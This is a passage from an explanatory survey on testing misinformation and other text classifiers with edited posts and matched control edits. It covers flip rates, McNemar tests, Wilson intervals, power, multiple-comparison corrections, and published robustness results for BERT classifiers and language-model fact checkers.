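| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The edits lowered the score on data from the familiar source and raised it on data from elsewhere. This is roughly what we would expect if the edits had made the model rely less on cues specific to the familiar source. The gain for sexism is large, and the other two gains are small. It isn't clear why the edits helped here but not with sentence pairs, though the tasks and the editing instructions both differed.

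The editing method also matters. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) compared human revisions of film reviews with those of a script that found influential words and replaced them with antonyms. Adding the script's versions to the training data lowered a logistic regression's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 81.6% to 74.2%, while adding the human versions left it at 81.8%. Both improved accuracy on human-edited test reviews, from 61.5% to 74.4% with the script's versions and 86.9% with the human ones. Testing only on the edited reviews would therefore have missed the drop in accuracy that the script caused on ordinary reviews.

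Something similar happened with HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases for hate-speech classifiers. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, took BERT models already trained on real tweets and trained them further on some of the test cases. The models then did much better on the remaining cases but significantly worse on real tweets.

For example, one tweet asking for a scholarship had spaces between the letters. Before the extra training, a model gave the correct label, "non-hateful", a probability of 98.46%, but afterwards it gave 1.39%. HateCheck, a test meant to expose weaknesses in models, includes spaced-out letters because people use them to disguise abuse, and every such case in it is hateful. The model had apparently learned from these cases to treat the spacing itself as a sign of hate.

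### When an untypical edit is still useful

These failures mostly concern training, and testing has a different purpose. A platform may want to know whether abuse written with extra spaces gets past its classifier, even if such posts are rare. Huang, Liu and Bowman found no advantage in training on edited examples but still recommend them for test sets.

The defence works as long as the tester claims no more than the edit can support. A verifier that has the bulletin and still accepts the 4,204 post has made a mistake, even if nobody would ever write that post. The post's rarity affects only how often the mistake will happen and how much it matters.

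When edited posts are awkwardly worded, a tester can trust evidence that a classifier missed a factual change more than evidence that it caught one. If an awkward edit changes the classifier's answer from "true" to "false", the classifier may have responded to the wording rather than the wrong fact. Wording is a much weaker explanation when the answer stays "true" despite both a wrong fact and bad grammar, unless the classifier happens to associate bad grammar with truth.

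Suppose a tester changes the case counts in 200 posts by at least 10%, and the verifier accepts 30 of the edited posts despite having the correct counts in its evidence. The tester can fairly report that the verifier accepted 15% of these edited posts, however untypical they are. To claim that it misses 15% of false posts in general, the tester would need a sample of the false posts that people actually write.

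## Measuring how far the classifier relies on a cue

Once the variants are checked, the tester runs the classifier on every original and every variant, then summarizes the thousands of labels in a few numbers. The useful measures compare each variant with its own original. Accuracy on the variants alone is a poor measure, because a program that labels every post "false" would score 100% on fact-changing edits.

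### Four measures

Let x_i be an original post, x_i′ its variant, f(x) the label that the classifier gives a text, and n the number of posts. The *flip rate* is the share of posts whose label changes:

FR = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x_i′) ≠ f(x_i)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. It usually makes sense to count only posts whose original the classifier labelled correctly, since a true post already labelled "false" can't show whether the classifier notices that it has become false. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which tested language models on maths problems with changed names and number formats, used a similar rule and counted a flip only when a right answer became wrong.

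The *mean change in predicted probability* uses the classifier's probability p(x) that a post is true:

Δp = (1/n) Σ [p(x_i′) − p(x_i)]

A negative value means the edit made the classifier rate the posts as less true on average. This measure picks up shifts too small to change a label, but shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

*Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both members correctly. With y_i and y_i′ as the correct labels,

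PA = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x_i) = y_i and f(x_i′) = y_i′]

Pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both the original and the edited post correctly, comes from contrast sets, where Gardner and colleagues require a model to be right on every member of a set. A program that always answers "false" has a pair accuracy of zero on fact-changing edits, because it gets all the true originals wrong. The tester needs both these and cue-changing edits, since cue-changing edits to true posts leave them true, and a program that always answers "true" would score 100% on them.

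Pair accuracy also depends on plain accuracy. If a model labels a share *a* of all the texts correctly, originals and variants together, its pair accuracy must be between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, therefore suggest also reporting how a model's consistency compares with what other models of the same accuracy could achieve. A score of 100% on their measure means the model is as consistent as its accuracy allows.

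The last measure is the *excess over the control edit*. Give every post both the edit of interest and a control edit. Let b be the number of posts that flip only under the edit of interest, and c the number that flip only under the control. Then

E = FR_edit − FR_control = (b − c) / n

Posts that flip under both edits drop out, as do posts that flip under neither.

### A worked example: changing the number

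Suppose a tester has 400 true posts like the Kerala one, and the classifier labels 376 of them correctly. (All figures in this example are invented.) The tester makes two versions of each post, one with a false number and one with a control rewording such as "has reported". The labels on the 376 correctly classified posts change as follows.

| | Flips under rewording | Doesn't flip under rewording | Total |
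|---|---|---|---|
| Flips under false number | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Doesn't flip under false number | 12 | 334 | 346 |
| Total | 23 | 353 | 376 |

The flip rate for the false number is 30/376, or 8.0%. Another sample of posts would have given a slightly different rate, so the tester should attach an interval. The Wilson interval suits a share like this one. With p̂ as the observed share and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

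[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

which here runs from 5.6% to 11.2%. The textbook alternative, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails when flips are rare. If none of 30 posts flipped, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as though the tester had proved that no post ever flips, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11.4%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) calls this kind of failure "fairly catastrophic" and offers the Wilson interval as one of several replacements.

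Making a number wrong flips 30 of the 376 posts, or 8.0%, and rewording that leaves the post true flips 23, or 6.1%. The difference is 7 posts, or 1.9 percentage points. If chance could easily produce a gap of that size, the result is not good evidence that the classifier responds to wrong numbers.

McNemar's test answers this from the discordant posts, the ones that flip under exactly one of the two edits. If the false number had no more effect than the rewording, each discordant post would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a fair coin. There are 31 of them, split 19 to 12. The exact version of the test adds up the probabilities of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

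p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summing k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts from the b + c discordant ones. The result is about 0.28. A fair coin would give a split this uneven more than a quarter of the time, so the test detects no response to the false number beyond the response to rewording.

The exact version is too cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios in which there was no real difference. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The exact version averaged 2%, so it also misses more real effects. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, C(b + c, b) / 2^(b + c), from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in these scenarios.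 In the example, the mid-p value is about 0.22, so the conclusion doesn't change.

The classifier gets both versions right only for the 30 posts that flip, so its pair accuracy is 30 of 400, or 7.5%. If it also answers "false" for the variants of the 24 posts it got wrong, it is right on 430 of the 800 texts, or 53.75%, and 7.5% is the lowest pair accuracy possible with that many correct answers.

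### Dropping the number

The tester now deletes the number from the same 376 posts, which flips the classifier's label on 150 of them, or 39.9%. The rewording is not a fair control here because it removes nothing. A classifier that tends to label a post as misinformation when any detail is missing would flip far more often after the deletion than after the rewording, whether or not it relied on figures.

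A better control is to delete something else of similar size, such as the date. This leaves "Kerala reported 1,204 new COVID-19 cases", which is still true. Deleting the date flips the classifier's label on 31 posts, or 8.2%, and 20 of these also flip when the number is deleted. Another 130 posts flip only when the number is deleted, and 11 flip only when the date is deleted. If the two deletions were equally likely to flip a post, chance would almost never produce a split this uneven. Deleting the number flips 119 more of the 376 posts than deleting the date, a difference of 31.6 percentage points.

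The two comparisons suggest that the classifier relies on the presence of a figure and not on its value. Removing the figure from a true post often makes the classifier stop labelling the post as true, but replacing a correct figure with a wrong one has no more detectable effect than rewording the sentence.

Deleting the date is a slightly conservative control. It removes three words ("On 14 July"), while deleting the figure removes one ("1,204"), so the size of the deletion can't explain the gap. If the classifier also treats dates as a sign of truth, deleting the date will flip extra posts and the gap will understate the classifier's reliance on figures. However, the post reads more oddly without its number ("reported new COVID-19 cases") than without its date, which could account for some of the gap. A second edit that changes the cue but reads naturally, such as replacing "1,204" with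 "about 1,200", would help to test this.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

A p-value of 0.28 doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the number's value. An interval on the excess is more informative, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends reporting intervals on paired differences, because noise that affects both members of a pair cancels. An approximate 95% interval is

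E ± 1.96 √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

The interval for the false number runs from −1.0 to 4.8 points, so the data are consistent with a classifier that doesn't respond to the value and with one that catches nearly 5% of the false numbers. The interval for the dropped number runs from 26 to 37 points, so in either case the classifier responds more to whether a number is present than to its value.

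*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this a rule for a related problem, detecting whether retraining has changed a language model's behaviour. Any report of "no change" must also give the largest change that the data don't rule out. A tester of misinformation classifiers can do the same by deciding beforehand how large an excess would matter. The result above is reassuring if that threshold is 5 points, but if it is 2 points, the test was too small to show whether the excess matters.

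### How closely the control must match

The best evidence that controls matter comes from outside misinformation research. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender was irrelevant. One small language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time, but it also did so 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence, changing about as many tokens. The first figure alone would therefore overstate the model's sensitivity to gender. A larger model did respond more to the gender swap than to the paraphrase, but only just, changing its answer 7.4% of the time compared with 6.0%.

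They also found that larger harmless edits cause more flips. As the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. A control that is much smaller than the edit of interest will therefore make almost any edit look important. For example, when expressive words like "really" were added to patients' messages, a 70-billion-parameter model's flip rate was 10 percentage points higher than when one fixed sentence was added, but only 2 points higher than with a paraphrase of matching size.

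Yang and colleagues kept the share of tokens changed in each paraphrase within half a percentage point of the share changed in the original edit. That precision isn't possible for a nine-word post, where one word is 11% of the text. For short posts, a realistic goal is to match the number of words changed and the type of change.

Running the same post through a language model several times, to measure the model's own randomness, is too weak a control. In the same study, edits changed the output more than reruns did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 no longer stood out when compared with a paraphrase.

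A control can also be too strong. If a paraphrase accidentally changes a post's meaning, some of its flips are justified, and the edit of interest is compared against a baseline that is too high. The edit may then have an effect even if the test can't distinguish it from the control's.

### How many posts the test needs

The smaller the excess, the more posts it takes to detect. *Power* is the probability that a test finds an effect of a given size, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes 80% as a common minimum. For McNemar's test at the 5% level, a standard approximation for the number of posts is

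n ≈ [ 1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − E²) ]² / E²

where d is the share of posts that are discordant. In the false-number comparison d was 31/376, or 8.2%. If that stays the same, detecting an excess of 5 points takes about 260 correctly labelled posts, while detecting the observed 1.9 points would take about 1,900. With 376 posts, the smallest excess the tester could reliably detect is about 4 points.

The tester has to estimate d in advance, and a pilot with 50 or 100 posts is a reasonable way to do so. Giving both edits to the same posts takes much less work than using separate samples. Across 40 pairs of language models tested on the same questions, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a formula for unpaired data required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as McNemar's test.

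### Several variants of one post

Trying several replacement numbers or names for each post guards against an unlucky choice, but variants of the same post are not independent observations. Suppose the tester in the example writes three false numbers and three rewordings for each post, and the classifier always labels the three false-number versions of a post alike and the three rewordings alike. The extra variants then add no information, but counting each one separately turns the 19 and 12 discordant posts into 57 and 36. In the simplest version of McNemar's test, which treats (b − c)/√(b + c) as a standard normal value, this lowers the p-value from 0.21 to 0.03 and makes the result appear statistically significant.

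The remedy is to treat the post as the unit. Kaplan asks each question in six paraphrases and, when estimating uncertainty, resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. A tester can likewise draw 376 posts at random with replacement, keep all the variants of each, and recompute the excess. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the excess varies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which serve the same purpose.

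There is also a version of McNemar's test for this situation. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used the adjusted test to compare patients' answers to several questions with their relatives' answers. For posts, let post k have n_k pairs, each made of one variant of interest and one control variant. Let b_k be the number of pairs in which only the variant of interest flips, and c_k the number in which only the control flips. With d_k = (b_k − c_k)/n_k,

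χ² = (Σ d_k)² / Σ d_k²

With one pair per post, this reduces to (b − c)²/(b + c), the ordinary test statistic. In the example with three identical variants, it also gives the ordinary value, 49/31, as it should.

Posts about the same event can be as closely related as variants of one post. If 80 of the posts concern one death, as in Twitter15, the tester should resample events instead of posts.

### Testing many cues at once

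A tester who checks ten cues with three sizes of edit runs 30 tests. If the classifier relies on none of the cues, a 5% significance threshold still produces 1.5 false alarms on average. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the cues it flags. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/30, and flags the k cues with the smallest p-values. It suits a first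 search for cues the classifier may rely on, while Holm's method suits a final claim about a particular classifier.

A correction for multiple comparisons has to count every test the tester ran. For this reason, the software described in *evalci* (2026) corrects for all the comparisons, not only those the user would like to report. Corrections can change the results considerably. When Yang and colleagues re-examined an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, they ran 120 tests against matched paraphrases. Only five remained significant after a Bonferroni correction within groups of 12, and none of those involved gender.

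Choosing a cue and testing it on the same posts causes a similar problem, because luck probably accounts for some of the strongest cue's apparent strength. Kaplan picked two of seven traits after a preliminary run and then wrote new questions for both.

### Shifts too small to flip a label

A classifier usually outputs "true" when p(x) is above some threshold, often 0.5. With that threshold, deleting a figure could lower p(x) from 0.96 to 0.71 without changing the label, while rewording another post could lower it from 0.51 to 0.49 and flip the label. The flip rate counts only the second change, although the first is more than ten times larger.

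In one experiment, Yang and colleagues asked language models whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gender. For Qwen3-32B, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But the probabilities moved consistently in one direction. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor", ln(p/(1 − p)), by about 0.5. Log-odds are useful here because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. A drop of 0.5 lowers a probability of 0.50 by about 12 points, but one of 0.99 by only about 0.6 points.

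An edit can strongly affect individual posts' scores even when the mean change is small, because increases on some posts offset decreases on others. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, replaced pronouns in online comments with the names of controversial public figures and scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 1. On Reddit comments, the average effect of any one name was small, between about −0.02 and +0.03. But the highest and lowest scores for the same comment, depending on the name used, differed by 0.107 on average. Of the comments labelled toxic before or after a swap, 10% to 40% were labelled toxic in only one of the two versions, depending on the threshold.

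The tester can therefore report the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, alongside Δp. Since this average is never negative, comparing it with zero is meaningless, and it needs the same comparison with a control edit as the flip rate does. Yang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a more refined measure of the same kind. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for all the labels before and after the edit, and M is their average,

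JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The measure is zero when the edit has no effect. They compute it for each text under both edits, then run a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. In their simulations, this test detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed. It requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial language models don't provide.

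Small shifts call for caution because a test on thousands of posts can detect a change of half a percentage point that would never affect anyone. Reporting the flip rate (the share of posts whose label changes) next to the probability shift shows readers whether users of the classifier would see any difference.

### UNMASK: from suspected cue to verified cue

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole sequence, from suspecting a cue to measuring whether a model uses it. Their main experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The steps were these:

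1. GPT-4o read batches of training examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A pattern might be "the second sentence contains a negation". This produced 625 candidates, which checking and merging reduced to 172.
2. Fisher's exact test, which measures how surprising an association would be if the pattern and the label were unrelated, screened every combination of pattern and label, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. An association had to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and hold up again on examples set aside for the purpose. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten best patterns.
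3. They checked whether each model predicted the associated label too often when the pattern was present but the label was wrong.
4. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern with as small an edit as possible. The line of code confirmed that the pattern had gone, and another language model, which didn't know the intended label, judged whether the correct label was still the same.
5. A paired t-test compared the model's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. A pattern counted as verified if the probability fell by more than 3 points on average with p below 0.01.

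A person audited 100 of the accepted edits, half of them from a second data set of online comments, and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, and this held in all three training runs. Removing the overlap in words between the two sentences had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "follows" by about 15 points. Three patterns that BERT used, all involving words like "never" and "no", had no detectable effect on RoBERTa, although both models had trained on the same data.

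For sentiment, Ravuru and Srivastava again found ten patterns in each of two collections of film reviews, such as the presence of "stupid" or "superb", with average odds ratios of about 5. They had enough examples to test five patterns in one collection and eight in the other. BERT relied on none of them, with average shifts of 0.3 and 0.7 points. The words predict the label because they express the reviewer's opinion, but when an edit removes one word and keeps the opinion, the rest of the review still conveys it. A strong association in the data is therefore a reason to test a cue, but it does not establish that the classifier relies on it.

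Ravuru and Srivastava did not run UNMASK on misinformation data. Their other tests used toxic comments and, for the discovery steps only, comparisons between chatbot answers. The method should work for a cue like "contains an exact figure", which is easy to write as code. It can't represent a publisher's style or the topic of a post, which are among the more important cues in misinformation collections.

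The method's largest weakness as a measurement is that it has no matched control edit. The t-test compares the shift in probability with zero, but the examples all carried the label associated with the pattern, and a model trained on such examples will often be nearly certain of that label. Almost any change to the text can then only lower the probability. The tiny shifts on film reviews suggest that rewriting alone does not always lower it, but that was a different task. When several patterns occur together, the method removes them all at once, which makes it hard to attribute the shift to any one of them.

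The null result is unclear for the one pattern that failed on both models. This pattern combines a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second, and its odds ratio of 10.0 was the highest of the ten. Removing it lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.4 points on average, more than the 6.7 and 6.8 points for two patterns that passed on BERT. But those two had 75 and 78 pairs of texts, and this one had 27. The test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, and it would have needed about 80 pairs to reach 80%. Ravuru and Srivastava think the models probably don't use the pattern, but with so few pairs, BERT could just as well be using it.

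## Results for classifiers that read only the post

Most published tests of text-only classifiers find that changing a fact in a post has little effect on the verdict. Several also find that rewording a post without changing its meaning can change the verdict. The flip rates, which measure how often an edit changes the verdict, are easy to misread because few of these tests include a matched control edit, and a classifier that has learned very little can look the most responsive to changed facts.

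### Early edits by hand

*Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, Guan and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the first such tests, which was small and informal. The researchers tested Fakebox, a detector that scores how much an article reads like real news. Fakebox labels an article "impartial" if it scores above 0.6, "biased" if below 0.4 and "unsure" in between. The researchers edited real articles that Fakebox had already labelled impartial.

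Zhou and colleagues replaced every "Walmart" with "Apple" in an article titled "Is the GOP losing Walmart?". The score fell by 0.0073, which could change the label only if an article was already almost exactly on the threshold. Swapping subject and object, for example by turning a report that police shot a gangster into one that the gangster shot a policeman, didn't change the score. They attributed this to the word counts staying the same. They also merged an article about Walmart, which scored 0.7151, with an unrelated one about politics in Cleveland, which scored 0.7652. The combined article made no sense and scored 0.8585.

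These are a few worked examples without a flip rate, so we can't tell from them how often Fakebox would miss a changed fact. It was also inaccurate on the unedited articles in this collection. Leaving out the "unsure" cases, it labelled 80% of the fake articles correctly but only 44% of the real ones. Its labels also describe how an article is written. Changing a company's name doesn't make the writing less impartial, so the unchanged label is a fault only if readers take "impartial" to mean "true", as many probably would because the product is called Fakebox.

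### Negations, names and intensifiers

Flores and Hao (2022) ran a more systematic test in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*. They trained one BERT classifier on LIAR, the set of short political statements, and another on a Kaggle collection of news from the 2016 US presidential election (not the Reuters corpus that Verma audited). They then made three kinds of edit and recorded the flip rate and the average change in the predicted probability of "fake".

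| Edit | Correct response | Flip rate, LIAR | Flip rate, Kaggle | Change in probability, LIAR | Change in probability, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negate sentences | Label flips | 15.5% | 0.3% | +0.021 | −0.0001 |
| Replace a politician with one from the other party | "Real" becomes "fake" | 20.0% | 4.0% | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Remove intensifiers such as "totally" | Label stays "fake" | 0.0% | 0.9% | +0.027 | −0.008 |

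The party swap is the easiest of the three to interpret because Flores and Hao kept only true statements that would become false if the name were replaced at random, such as one about John Kerry rejecting suggestions of US involvement in a coup in Turkey. A classifier can label both the original and the altered statement correctly only if its label flips, so its pair accuracy can't exceed 20.0% on LIAR or 4.0% on Kaggle.

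The negation results are less reliable because the script looked for words such as "is" and "should" and added or removed "not", which does not always reverse the meaning of a whole text. But the flip rate of 0.3% is far too low for bad negations to explain.

The LIAR classifier was more sensitive than the Kaggle one, and Flores and Hao suggest this may be because LIAR's statements are less polarised and more focused on facts. Its sensitivity does not necessarily show that it understood more, because it was only 57.5% accurate, about one point better than always answering "real". The Kaggle classifier was 98.8% accurate on its own data.

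A classifier that has learned little will often give probabilities near 0.5, where a small change can flip the label. That would explain how the party swap flipped a fifth of the LIAR labels while moving the average probability by only 0.052. If the classifier had confidently told the original and altered versions apart, the probability would have moved by nearly 1. The Kaggle classifier was probably much more certain of its answers, in which case a similar change would rarely have flipped a label.

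A good control edit could have settled this, but removing intensifiers is a poor one. Flores and Hao removed them only from false statements, and on LIAR this made the classifier slightly more likely to answer "fake". That change can't flip a label that is already "fake", so the flip rate of zero doesn't show that the classifier was stable. They acknowledge that their classifiers may not respond to any of the three edits.

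Their analysis of individual words is another reason to be cautious about the party swap. In the Kaggle classifier, some of the most influential words were names that appeared only once or twice in the data, such as "Sanford", "Marco" and "Gore". Very common names such as "Trump" and "Obama" had an average influence near zero. Some of the 4.0% of flips may therefore reflect which name the researchers happened to draw.

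### Training the classifier on the edits

Neither BERT classifier had seen edited texts in training, so perhaps they only needed to be trained on some. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* tests this possibility. The researchers took articles from The New York Times, deleted a few occurrences of "not" or "no", and inserted the same number elsewhere. They used a language model, GPT-2, to choose the places where a negation would read most naturally. Because the number of negations stayed the same, a classifier could not succeed by counting them.

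They then trained Grover, a neural network built to detect machine-written news, to tell the edited articles from the originals.

| What Grover had to distinguish | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Original articles from ones with 2 negation edits | 53% |
| Original articles from ones with 6 negation edits | 65% |
| Original articles from ones with 10 negation edits | 65% |
| Human-written articles from fully machine-written ones | 94% |
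| Human-written articles from ones with a single machine-written sentence | 95% |

This test is stronger evidence than the earlier ones because the last row shows that Grover could detect one machine-written sentence in a long article. Its low score on articles with two negations therefore can't be due to a general inability to detect small changes. With ten statements reversed, it still detected only 47% of the altered articles. Its better-than-chance accuracy with six or ten edits may come partly from awkwardly placed negations.

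Some of the expected labels are doubtful, though. People who judged the articles with two edits recognised 59% of the altered ones, even with the negations highlighted. The researchers checked the misjudged cases and found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them. Some of the articles that Grover failed to flag may therefore have contained little false information.

Grover did better on machine-written additions to news articles, telling false from true with 71% accuracy. But an addition counted as false if any statement in it was false, so false additions tended to be longer, and a simple classifier using only length was 56% accurate. Grover's accuracy fell to 62% on additions of up to ten words.

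### Figures the classifier never receives

For some classifiers, a tester can predict the result of a number edit without running the test. The COVID-19 tweet detector in *A Large Language Model LLM Approach to COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (2026) deletes all numbers while cleaning the text. "Kerala reported 1,204 new COVID-19 cases on 14 July" and the version with 4,204 become the same string of words before they reach the model, so the flip rate must be zero.

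Verma's cleaning of the Reuters corpus also removes digits, since it replaces every character except letters and apostrophes with a space. The simple models that reached an F1 of about 0.98 on that corpus therefore never saw a digit, so they could not have learned whether the figures in the articles were right.

Another way of cleaning text removes the exact numbers but keeps a sign that they were there. *LynyrdSkynyrd at WNUT-2020 Task 2* (2020) describes an entry in a competition to identify informative tweets about COVID-19, not to judge whether they were true. The team found that its classifier was sensitive to place names and numerals because of patterns in the training data. In one version of the data, they replaced each numeral with a marker that recorded only how many digits it had. This makes 1,204 and 4,204 identical, but the marker still shows that the tweet contains a four-digit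 number. A misinformation classifier trained on text cleaned this way could learn that exact figures go with the label "true", but it could not learn which figures are correct.

It makes sense to read the cleaning code before interpreting a flip rate of zero. If the code deletes digits, the changed numbers never reach the model, so the result doesn't show how the model would have responded to them.

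### Verdicts that change when the truth does not

Classifiers can also fail in the opposite direction, by changing their verdict after a small rewording. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, searched for such rewordings. Averaged over four classifiers, the most effective search changed the verdict for 90% of news articles in a test for extreme political bias, 84% of sentences in a test for propaganda and 62% of rumour threads from Twitter. In one propaganda example, replacing "homes" with "houses" in a sentence about hurricane damage in Puerto Rico changed the verdict.

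These percentages are not comparable with the 0.3% and 15.5% for negation, because the searches tried roughly 900 versions of each text on average, while Flores and Hao made one edit chosen in advance. A single synonym swap would flip far fewer verdicts than these searches did.

The rewordings didn't always keep the meaning either. Przybyła and colleagues reviewed 80 successful attacks, taking the 20 that their automatic measure rated best from each of four tasks. They judged that 82.5% of the 80 kept the meaning sufficiently intact, but only 12 of the 20 attacks on rumour threads did. A single changed word matters more in a tweet than in a long article that repeats its main point, so the 62% for rumours probably includes many cases where it was reasonable for the verdict to change.

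More capable models weren't reliably harder to fool. In three of the four tasks, BERT resisted attacks better than two much larger language models from Google's Gemma family. Verma found a similar pattern without using attacks. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, did better than the simple models on held-out articles from the Reuters corpus, with an F1 of 0.9993. But when the training and test articles came from different subject categories, its average precision fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for a simple model.

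Changing the tone of a whole article can also change a classifier's verdict. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) tested this with news articles rewritten to sound more positive, negative or neutral. On a collection based on PolitiFact's ratings, a detector's average F1 score fell from 72.66% for the original articles to 64.16% for the positive rewrites.

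Accuracy or F1 alone can hide much of the effect of these rewrites. Of 89 articles, 23 received a different verdict, a flip rate of 26%. Sixteen correct verdicts became wrong and seven wrong ones became right, so the number of correct verdicts fell by only nine. Nineteen of the 23 flips were towards "fake".

Some of these flips may not be mistakes. An expert compared samples of the originals and rewrites and found that all of the neutral rewrites preserved the facts, but only 70% of the negative ones did. Those that didn't had often altered a quotation. Rewriting a whole article also changes much more than its tone, so some of the flips may have nothing to do with sentiment.

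A narrower edit changes only who is speaking. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) had six language models judge identical statements, varying whether the speaker appeared to be a man, a woman or neither. The share of statements on which a model's verdict changed ranged from 5.8% to 23.6%. The highest rate was for Llama-3.2 3B, a small model that changed its verdict on about 23% of statements whichever two versions the researchers compared. That looks more like general instability than a response to gender, and the study calls it "instability bias".

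The direction of the flips is better evidence that gender itself mattered. Five of the models flipped significantly more often in one direction than the other. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B, for example, labelled statements "false" more often when the speaker was a man, although the effects were small. But without a paraphrase control like the one Yang and colleagues used, it is hard to say how much of any model's flip rate is due to gender.

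### Language models judging a paragraph alone

Newer language models know far more than BERT, but the 14 that Jiang and colleagues tested scored close to chance at detecting false details in financial news. The test used RFC-BENCH, the team's collection of real news paragraphs and altered versions. Given one paragraph and no other information, the models had to say whether it was true. Accuracy ranged from 45.2% for GPT-5 Mini to 53.6% for DeepSeek-reasoner, compared with about 50% for guessing. These figures exclude answers that did not fit the required format, and four models each gave more than 800 of those. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped a little. GPT-4.1 reached 58.4% with two examples, and GPT-5 Mini rose to 57.5% with eight.

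In a second task, the models received the original paragraph with the altered one and had to classify the change as a reversed direction, a changed number, a stronger tone or a different cause. GPT-5 Mini scored highest, with 97.7%, after scoring lowest on the first task. A simple classifier that compared only features such as length, punctuation and shared words did much worse than the typical language model, so obvious traces of the editing don't explain the high scores.

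Jiang and colleagues attribute the contrast to a tendency to accept any plausible text unless an alternative is in view. That may be part of it, but the two tasks also require different knowledge. If revenue grew by 8% in one paragraph and by 28% in the other, anyone can see that a number has changed without knowing anything about the company. To judge the 28% version alone, a model has to know the company's results. The news dates from April to December 2025, too late for most of these models to have read it in training. A careful human with no internet access would also score about 50%, for the same reason.

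The high score on the second task therefore doesn't show that the models knew enough to reject the false paragraphs but failed to use that knowledge. They never had to decide which of the two versions was true. A closer comparison would have shown them both versions without identifying the original and asked them to choose. The models are about a year old, but a newer one would have the same difficulty with any figure published after its training.

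There are still signs that the models relied on cues. A model with no relevant information should score about 50%, but GPT-5 Mini scored 45.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 45.7%. The collection has 1,826 pairs of paragraphs, so a shortfall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Something in the wording seems to have led the models towards the wrong answer.

The error analysis suggests some possible explanations. A model rejected a genuine report projecting that Tesla's earnings would fall by nearly 30% in 2025, citing a lack of verification. A model also accepted an altered story about McDonald's that contained made-up figures but read like a Reuters report. A model that tends to reject startling forecasts and accept text in a news agency's style could easily do worse than chance on this collection. Jiang and colleagues didn't edit the style separately from the facts, so this explanation remains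 a guess.

Missing information is a less complete explanation for poor results when the facts are well known. Wan and colleagues built two collections from questions with known answers, turning each correct answer into a true statement and a plausible wrong answer into a false one. One true statement is that people were last on the Moon in December 1972. Such facts appear in many of the texts that language models train on, so the models they tested had probably been trained on at least some of the relevant information, although smaller ones may not have retained it. Yet the seven detectors, two prompted language models and five trained classifiers, did only slightly better than guessing.

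### What happens when a cue is reversed

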